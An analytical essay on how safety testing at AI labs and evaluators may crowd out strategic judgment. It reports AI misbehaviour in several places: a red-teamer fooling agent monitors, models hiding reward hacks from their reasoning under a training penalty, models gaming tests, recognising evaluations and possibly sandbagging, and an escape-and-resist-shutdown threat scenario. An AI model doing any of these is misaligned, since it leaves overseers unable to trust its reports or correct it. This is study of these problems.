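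METR's scheduled work evidently did not prevent it from starting the new, much less defined workstream during a busy period. The report covering September to November lists evaluations of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. METR now says that a time-horizon measurement takes one to two weeks. At that rate, five evaluations in a row would take five to ten of the thirteen weeks. In the same months, METR was also running a trial with around 40 software developers and building longer tasks.

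The scheduled work seems to have helped the open-ended work. METR says that its risk assessment workstream grew out of its long experience evaluating models, and that its assessment of GPT-5 inspired it to attempt the same for the whole industry. This is the case where *g*, the extent to which one task makes the other harder, is negative. METR still assigns people to broad questions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how some METR staff recently spent months investigating how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

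Some of METR's work is hard to classify as either scheduled testing or open-ended thinking. For the company-wide assessment it published in 2026, METR sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and try to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same. The test had a clear target, but its conclusion also depended on somebody noticing how the researcher's position differed from a model's.

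METR was hiring at the same time, so it may have had more people rather than better-protected time for open-ended thinking. That would fit an earlier staff shortage better than crowding out. METR also has no product to launch and can, within limits, choose which models to test, whereas a company's safety team cannot skip a release to make time for other questions.

UK AISI publishes its programme of work but not how it divides its time. It says it studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years of testing, which is more than one a month. It lists six areas of work: hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. It published its first analysis of the trends across all this testing after those two years. It also says that the analysis "should not be read as a forecast", and that its evaluations do not capture everything that will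 determine AI's real-world effects.

That could mean testing left little time for broader questions. But a report on test results will be mostly about tests anyway, and it could equally reflect a sensible limit on what a government body says in public, since staff may have been giving ministers franker judgments privately.

Anthropic describes several teams whose subjects are broader than any release. One is the Anthropic Institute, its group for studying AI's effects on the world. The institute's published agenda covers how AI spreads through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and research done by AI. According to the recruitment notice from its launch, the institute is building "a small analytical staff" to pull parts of that agenda together and communicate the results. This is good evidence that Anthropic wants some people to think about how these subjects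 fit together, outside the release cycle, but poor evidence of how much they do so, because the notice gives no hours and the same staff will also have to promote the work.

Even a team with a broad subject may spend much of its time measuring. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how AI affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, measures these effects, and turns what it learns into new evaluations and product changes. There is nothing wrong with this work, but it means that outsiders cannot tell how much time an organisation has for strategic judgment by counting the people on teams with broad subjects.

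OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks leave out how many people do the testing and what other work they do. Spending data don't provide this information either. Epoch AI, a research group that breaks down the spending of three AI companies, cannot separate Anthropic's total staff costs from its other expenses, let alone isolate the cost of its safety staff.

### Compute is not hours

The clearest figure on how a company divides its resources between safety and other research is for compute, the processing power researchers use to train, run and test models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies measure three things, including how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic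 Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The 6% figure is an estimate of safety work's share of Anthropic's compute over a single week. It does not represent the share of effort, because, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability. It also excludes separate compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for misuse. If one counts only the research that AI itself carries out, the safety share is about 12%.

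Even a perfect estimate of the safety team's share of a company's compute would not show whether testing displaces open-ended thinking. METR's method for finding a model's time horizon takes about a thousand runs, all of which use compute, while a researcher who spends two weeks working out whether the main danger has changed uses almost none. If a safety team did more testing and less of this thinking, its share of compute would go up. A rise from 6% to 10% could therefore mean that the company was taking safety more seriously, or that testing was crowding out strategic judgment.

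Anthropic has a reasonable motive for tracking compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", and could therefore help to enforce a future slowdown. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

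Any such scheme needs rules about what counts as safety. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests rules that would rather mislabel harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and that treat activities needing little compute as negligible. Treating those activities as negligible makes good sense for slowing down AI, because a company cannot train a much better model without a great deal of compute, but it would be badly misleading as a guide to the health of a safety team, because those activities include most of the team's thinking.

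How human researchers divide their time between activities would be a better measure for this purpose. It is one of fourteen metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for tracking the automation of AI research, and automated time-tracking software would record it. The list also includes the number and seniority of researchers, and the distribution of compute. Chan and colleagues consider headcount and compute relatively straightforward for companies to report. Time allocation would take somewhat more effort, because somebody has to build and install the software and address privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues suggest outside organisations could help by developing the tools.

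Chan and colleagues want to know, among other things, whether people still spend enough time overseeing research that AI increasingly carries out. Their proposal does not aim to test Gresham's law. To test for crowding out, a company would have to divide that oversight time further, into scheduled tests and open-ended assessment. The software would probably recognise the tests more easily, because an evaluation dashboard on the screen is a clear sign of testing, whereas a researcher looking at a blank document could be doing almost anything. A short weekly diary would be less precise but might work better.

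To estimate how much of its research AI now leads, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家. The same records could presumably show how many of the safety teams' tasks were scheduled tests and how many were attempts to work out what the tests were missing. This would count tasks rather than hours, and one task may take ten minutes or a month. None of the figures above from Anthropic, METR or the British institute is in hours, so the claim that testing takes time from judgment inside these organisations rests mostly on the general law and on the way releases work.

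### Whether automation gives the time back

If scheduled testing leaves too little time for open-ended thinking, AI may soon solve that problem. Chan and colleagues write that automating routine work, such as writing code and running experiments, could give human researchers more time for oversight. Safety organisations have begun to hand some of this work to AI. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for instance, it used an automated review of the model's reasoning, which detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

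Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows how much time automation can save. Each week, an automated system picks out about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work for closer examination. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers, IT之家 reports. No team of a normal size could read 100,000 transcripts a week, so much of this checking would otherwise never have happened. Reading 50 leaves most of the week free, but this only helps if the system chooses the right ones.

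Automation may also reach the scheduled work first. In early 2026, METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or an understanding of an opponent. Those results are most of a year old, and agents have improved since. But if the difference persists, it would be natural for AI to run the tests and for people to think about what the results mean and what the tests leave out.

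*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in other fields, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. A safety team that saved time with AI might likewise run more tests and accumulate more uninterpreted results, without gaining any time to interpret them.

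Self-reported savings also need some caution. In a METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools were making them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and today's are far better, so the survey may well be right that scientists now save time. The trial is still a good reason to record hours instead of asking people to remember them.

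How any saved time is used will depend on managers. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could use it to advance AI capabilities, which would create more to oversee. A faster release schedule would also create more to oversee. If automation halved the work per release in the illustrative budget, from 90 staff-weeks to 45, six releases a year would leave the team 450 staff-weeks for open-ended work. Twelve releases a year would leave 180, the same as before automation.

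## How a proxy comes to be treated as the goal

Extra time for open-ended work only helps people who can see that a question is still open. A researcher who knows that nobody has asked whether the company is watching the wrong danger, but has been too busy to ask, could use a free month to look into it. A researcher who equates good test results with safety would probably spend that month producing more test results, because they don't realise there is anything else to ask.

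A test score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. A proxy can mislead an organisation in two ways. In surrogation, people mistake the proxy for the goal, even though it may still track the goal as well as it ever did. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, pressure to improve a proxy weakens its link to the goal. That can happen even when everybody remembers that the proxy is not the goal.

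### When people forget what a score stands for

The term surrogation comes from Choi, Hecht and Tayler's *Lost in Translation* (2012). They start from attribute substitution, the idea in psychology that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may run a satisfaction survey. It is easier to look up the survey score than to judge whether customers are satisfied, so managers may start making decisions as if the score were the satisfaction itself.

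In two experiments, Choi and colleagues varied how managers were paid. Managers were more likely to treat a measure as if it were the strategic goal (surrogation) when their pay depended on a single measure of that goal than when it depended on several. This is probably because two measures of the same goal will sometimes give different results, which reminds people that neither is the goal.

The same researchers looked for a remedy for surrogation in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). People who had chosen the strategy were less prone to it. Deliberating about the strategy did not have this effect, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that taking part in the choice itself appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation, a strong conclusion to draw from one study.

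Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online to stand in for managers and make decisions about a short business case. Each was randomly assigned fixed or performance-related pay, and a company culture that stressed either control or flexibility. Performance pay significantly increased surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents), but the experiment found no effect of culture. It could easily have missed one, because each of the four groups had only about 20 people and reading about a culture is a weak substitute for working in one.

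If these results carry over to AI safety, the people most at risk are those who inherit tests and thresholds that somebody else chose. They would need a say in which dangers the organisation tests for, not just invitations to strategy meetings. The results also suggest that a safety framework should use several different measures of each danger. But this extrapolates from experiments on managers' pay to a setting where the measures mostly describe models, and the experiments do not show how common surrogation is among safety staff. METR's warnings about its own time horizons suggest that people who build a metric often know its faults well. An executive who sees the number in one line of a summary is probably more likely to forget those faults.

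Akinyele gives an example from accounting that is close to safety testing. Auditors who must follow a set audit programme can come to equate completing it with doing a good audit, although the programme is only a minimum. Akinyele also describes lecturers who raise grades late in the term to get better student evaluations. This seems to be a different problem, because the lecturers presumably know that popularity is not good teaching and are exploiting the difference, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

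### Four ways the link breaks

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail once people select or act on it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant needs nothing more than luck. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a safety test. Each version's score *s*, measured from the average, is its true safety *g* plus an error *e*. If *g* and *e* are independent and follow bell curves with variances V and W, the best estimate of the true safety of a version that scores *s* is

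E(g | s) = s × V / (V + W)

When the variance in true quality (V) equals the variance from measurement noise (W), a version that scores 10 points above average is only about 5 points better than average. The top scorer was probably helped by luck. Testing each version more often reduces W, and so reduces this overestimate.

More testing of the same kind does not help with the other three variants. In the extremal variant, the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds over the usual range but fails outside it. For chatbots that only write text, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses may be a fair guide to the harm it could do. But a much more capable agent might do harm while carrying out an innocent request, so it could refuse every dangerous one and still be unsafe.

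The causal variant arises when people change the proxy without affecting the goal. A developer might notice that models scoring well on an ethics quiz also tend to behave well, and then train the next model on the quiz. Its score will rise, but its behaviour may not improve, because the quiz answers did not cause the earlier models' good behaviour.

In the adversarial variant, someone or something with a different aim exploits the proxy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites METR's descriptions of leading models exploiting the testing software or visible test cases instead of completing the task.

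Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against diagnosing a variant from its symptoms. Any of the four causes could make a score rise while safety does not, so testers need evidence of the particular mechanism before they can choose a remedy.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google provides that kind of evidence. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as the shortcuts known as reward hacks. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa reported that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by no longer writing about shortcuts.

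The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model.

| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

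Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by about a quarter, but an organisation that watched only the first number would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. It might then have applied the penalty to every later model. Relative to the signs of hacking in the solutions, talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by roughly 70% (0.39 divided by 1.26 is 0.31).

The third number is a share of all hacks, so it understates how much hidden cheating grew. Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the beginning and didn't mention 112 of those hacks. If hacks then rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 1,260 by the end and about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. The model would still have mentioned about 800 hacks, so a careful reader of its reasoning might have caught most of the cheating long after a count of suspicious words had become badly misleading.

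Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause. This fits the causal variant well, because talk of hacking is a by-product of hacking, and training a model not to talk about hacking does not stop it from hacking.

OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) explains that a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model's reasoning, it still cheated, though less often, and no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. Written reasoning was an imperfect guide even without such a penalty. In an Anthropic experiment the same year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a planted hint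 in only about a quarter of the cases where it had changed its answer to match. Dragan and Popa say the accidental run illustrates why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

In this episode, Google needed both numbers and judgment. It discovered that one metric was misleading by using two others and a comparison run, but somebody first had to doubt a number that was moving in the right direction. A team that already treats the metric as the goal has no reason to doubt it.

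### Tests that do not measure what their names suggest

A proxy can also be poor before anyone optimises for it. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test called "harmlessness" that actually measures how often a model uses rude words, for example, would have little construct validity.

For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles presenting benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare language models. The experts found problems with the definitions of what was being measured, the choice of tasks and the scoring of answers. Ulurmak and Kurban report that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Readers of the other 84% could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

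Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test for dangers specified in advance, for instance with a fixed list of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of a known danger, 5 cover well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety tests usually ignore, and only 2 look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

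A benchmark needs a defined task and a scoring rule, so it is bound to favour dangers that someone has already described. People may be looking for unforeseen dangers by other means. A review of benchmarks would not pick up those efforts, so it does not prove that measurement has crowded out curiosity. The two exceptions also show that structured testing can reveal unforeseen problems. In one, researchers had language models write many new tests and found unexpected ways for models to fail.

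The scoring is a bigger worry. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction on principled grounds. With pass-or-fail scoring, a model that occasionally swears could get the same score as one that occasionally explains how to make a nerve agent.

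Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. For each kind, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Two of their published results do not follow from their formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their refusal rates and frequencies.

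| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Not refused per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the model would let through about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm. Even the number of requests let through does not measure harm, because one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than a thousand sexual stories. Someone has to judge severity before using the last column to make a decision about risk.

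### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests also rely on the assumption that a model will behave the same way outside the test as it did during it. That assumption fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better at those times.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Whenever it does not think it is in a test, it misbehaves at a rate *q*. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of

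(1 − r) × q

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 2.5% of them. If a later model with the same 5% rate recognises 90%, they will see it in 0.5%. The safety score has improved fivefold, although the later model would misbehave just as often in real use. More capable models are likely to be better at spotting tests, so an organisation's safety scores could improve year after year for this reason alone.

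Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured the first part of this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Humans scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

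Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests, and the headline figures do not show how much.

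The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that recognises such a test could deliberately do badly. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, so at least one company treats this as a routine check. Recognition weakens the evidence less when a model misbehaves, because testers then have little reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere, unless the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing real was at stake.

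### Sudden jumps in ability

The AI researcher Lun Wang argued in May 2026 that tests built for today's models fail silently when the next model differs in kind. Saturation is visible because scores bunch together at the top, but a test that fails silently still produces ordinary-looking scores that no longer mean what they used to. A set of biology questions might have been a good guide to danger when models could only answer questions. If the next model can also order materials and direct a laboratory, the same score may mean much greater danger.

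Existing tests may also miss a new ability. Cheng points to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be better than all current models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Such a model could more easily hide its intentions from a monitor that reads the reasoning. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

How worrying this is depends partly on whether abilities appear suddenly. In the early 2020s, researchers reported many "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some of these jumps come from the choice of metric.

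For example, a task might have ten steps, with an answer counting only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would see almost no change for a long time and then a leap, even though the left-hand column improves steadily throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic, where the jumps largely disappeared once they gave partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also deliberately produced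 apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing harsh enough metrics.

This is a good argument for better measurement, because an evaluator who had recorded the chance of getting each step right would have seen the improvement coming without any special insight into the new model. But in the real world, partial success often has no effect either. A cyberattack that needs ten successful steps does no damage if the ninth fails, so the danger can rise as abruptly as the numbers in the right-hand column even though the skill improves smoothly.

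Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later found that the choice of metric does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they tracked how well models predicted text during training. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their text prediction reached a certain quality, and then their scores began to rise. This happened even with continuous metrics, which give partial credit.

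In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning of such jumps. When they gave a weaker model extra training on a task, the ability appeared earlier than it otherwise would have. This sometimes let them predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. These studies used models far weaker than today's, so the method may now give more or less warning.

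A model can differ in kind from earlier ones without any jump in its test scores, so the dispute about metrics resolves less than it appears to. Giving an existing model a long-term memory, or permission to change a company's code, could immediately change how dangerous it is. Snell and colleagues' method also requires someone to name the task in advance. Partial credit and extra training would not have revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its reasoning to people who had not thought to test for it.

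## Why outsiders ask for numbers and how worries become thresholds

Many people who run safety tests know that the tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. They keep producing scores partly because people outside the organisation want them. A minister who hears that a company's experts consider a model safe cannot see how they reached that opinion, and may wonder whether the launch date influenced it. If the company provides a test score, the minister can ask how the company produced it, have someone else repeat the test, and compare the result with last year's.

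### Distrust and auditing

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and experts adopt standard calculations mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," he wrote. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936, the law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Under attack from opponents including railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies, the Corps gradually turned its rough estimates into uniform rules. Experts in more secure positions kept more discretion. When a committee of the British Parliament wanted a standard way to tell sound life insurers from unsound ones in 1853, actuaries replied that this took skilled judgment, and they largely avoided such a standard.

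If Porter is right, we should expect a young safety institute with little authority to publish scores from standard tests and avoid saying in public what they mean overall. The British institute fits this, since it cannot block a release and warns readers not to treat its report on trends as a forecast. So does the American centre, with its focus on "demonstrable risks". METR fits less well. It has no official authority either, and its best-known product is a number, but its 2026 assessment of four AI companies was a written judgment. Porter's argument implies that METR would turn to numbers if it faced heavier criticism. That may happen. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

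A company under scrutiny will probably offer numbers while outsiders can hurt it, and go back to relying on its own judgment once they can't.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. An auditor visiting a university cannot easily judge the teaching, but can check whether the university has a procedure for monitoring it and follows that procedure. Audits therefore come to check what is auditable, and organisations build procedures that produce records for auditors. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. In "decoupling", a few staff keep the auditors satisfied while everyone else carries on as before. In "colonisation", the auditors' values take over the organisation's main work.

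If Power is right, paperwork will increase, though it may not contain scores. A company could satisfy its auditors with signed approvals and reports filed on time even if nobody had thought hard about the danger.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic pays an outside firm about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy also provides for outside experts to audit Anthropic's judgment by reviewing the reasoning in its risk reports and publishing their disagreements. Anthropic has to commission a full review of this kind only if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

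Anthropic can also invite reviews voluntarily. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the report itself. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Outsiders therefore do check Anthropic's judgment, but on weaker terms than they check its procedures.

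### From a worry to a threshold

A worry such as "AI might get out of control" is too vague for anyone to check whether a company has dealt with it. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, turned one version of it into a threshold.

The first step in turning the worry about losing control into a threshold was to describe a scenario in which a model copies itself onto rented computers, earns or steals the money to pay for them, and adapts when people try to shut it down. People can argue about whether each part of this scenario is plausible, but they also stop discussing other ways to lose control, such as a model that stays where it is while people come to depend on it.

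The escape scenario requires a capability that researchers called autonomous replication and adaptation. They can study this capability before any model escapes. But the risk also depends on whether a model would try to escape and how quickly people would notice.

Testers then need tasks that stand in for the capability. Anthropic's tasks included setting up a copy of its own service for developers and writing a simple computer worm. Others can repeat such tasks on the next model and compare the results, though each task is much shorter and tidier than what a model would have to do to survive on the internet while people hunted for it.

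The next step is to set a cut-off. A model would cross Anthropic's if it succeeded in at least one in ten attempts on at least half of the tasks, according to *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of company policy with British government guidance. Anyone with the results could then tell whether a model had crossed the cut-off, and Anthropic could not easily explain the results away.

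The cut-off also throws away a lot of information. With ten tasks, a model that succeeds at five of them once in ten attempts, and never at the others, meets the cut-off with an overall success rate of 5%, while a model that always succeeds at four tasks and never at the other six falls below it with a success rate of 40%. Counting one success in ten makes some sense, because an escaped model could keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the model would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

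Luck also affects the result. If testers gave the first model ten attempts at each of its five tasks, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, on any one task and 0.65⁵, or about 12%, on all five. The testers would usually report that the model was below a threshold it had reached.

IAPS instead objected that nobody could easily translate the cut-off into a level of risk to society. It preferred thresholds that state the risk itself, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. That number means far more than a pass rate, but no test can produce it. Somebody would have to estimate it, and outsiders would again have to decide whether to trust the estimate.

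The last step is a required response. Crossing the line would have obliged Anthropic to adopt its "ASL-3" protections, which are stronger measures against theft and misuse. The main benefit of the procedure is that the company commits itself before it has a valuable model waiting for release, and others can check whether it keeps its word. However, the company also has to choose its response when it understands the danger least.

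In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint", which would trigger further evaluation and faster preparation but not automatically stronger protections. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that these capabilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3. That conclusion may well have been right, but a company would also be likely to reach it if the commitment had become inconvenient. Outsiders can at least argue about the change, because Anthropic had published the threshold and then had to withdraw it publicly.

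The same update includes some of the most direct evidence that measurement commitments can displace better work. Anthropic had promised to assess a model comprehensively after every three months of accumulated improvements, and extended the interval to six months. It found that the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is what Power meant by colonisation, since a schedule that reassured outsiders had started to determine what staff did. However, Anthropic was explaining why it had relaxed a commitment, and the displaced work was better testing rather than strategic judgment.

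### How three companies word their thresholds

Thresholds have mostly stayed verbal, and Anthropic's have become more so, which suggests that outsiders' demand for numbers has had limited influence on how thresholds are written. The table compares the lowest threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's 2025 framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

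| Company | Who gets help | How much help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
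| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios |

None of these thresholds contains a test score, and people have to decide what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "severe". OpenAI's threshold names a baseline year, which makes its comparison the most specific. Google DeepMind's is the most specific about consequences because it refers to expected harm as well as ability. Google DeepMind also uses early-warning tests with an alert level, so a score can serve as a warning, but the company uses a fuller assessment to decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

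Thresholds for automated AI research more often include numbers, such as OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling in the pace of progress. Even so, a company can decide that it has met a threshold without relying on a measurement. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based its November 2026 declaration that it had met its threshold on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

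In 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It also dropped a rule that testers should allow for a sixfold increase in computing power between the tested model and the threshold, because the science was not mature enough to support a precise margin. Under the version of the policy in force since July 2026, a developer whose models reach a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. The policy lists measures that the argument will probably need, but it does not specify a result that would settle whether the risk is contained.

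This counts against the simple version of the thesis, because these policies now rely more on judgment and less on measurement. But the judgment is the company's own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough.

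Anthropic's promise has also become weaker. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In the current version, Anthropic separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

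The two changes can happen separately. A company could promise firmly to stop unless an outside panel accepted its argument, or it could set a numerical threshold without promising to do anything if a model crossed it. Porter's account suggests the changes might still happen together because both give insiders back some of the discretion that distrustful outsiders had taken away.

### What the law asks companies to report

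Two sets of rules now require companies to report on these risks. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, also from 2025, is a transparency law for the largest developers.

| Question | EU | California | Number or argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models do the rules cover? | The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Number |
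| What harm counts? | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through listed routes | Argument in the EU, number in California |
| Where are the thresholds? | The company defines measurable "risk tiers" | The company describes its own thresholds | Something measurable in the EU, either in California |
| How large is the risk? | An estimate in figures or words, with reasons for accepting it | A summary of the company's assessment | Argument |
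| How soon must it report a serious incident? | In 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Number |

Officials and courts need definite answers about which companies a law covers and whether a report was late, so numbers are useful there. Neither set of rules requires companies to express the overall danger as a score. The European code even calls for some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and for companies to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier, which they can give as a range of dates.

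A regulator may find it easier to penalise a late report than a weak argument. If so, Power's problem would arise in enforcement even though the rules leave room for judgment. Pressure for such checks is growing. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning how they can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

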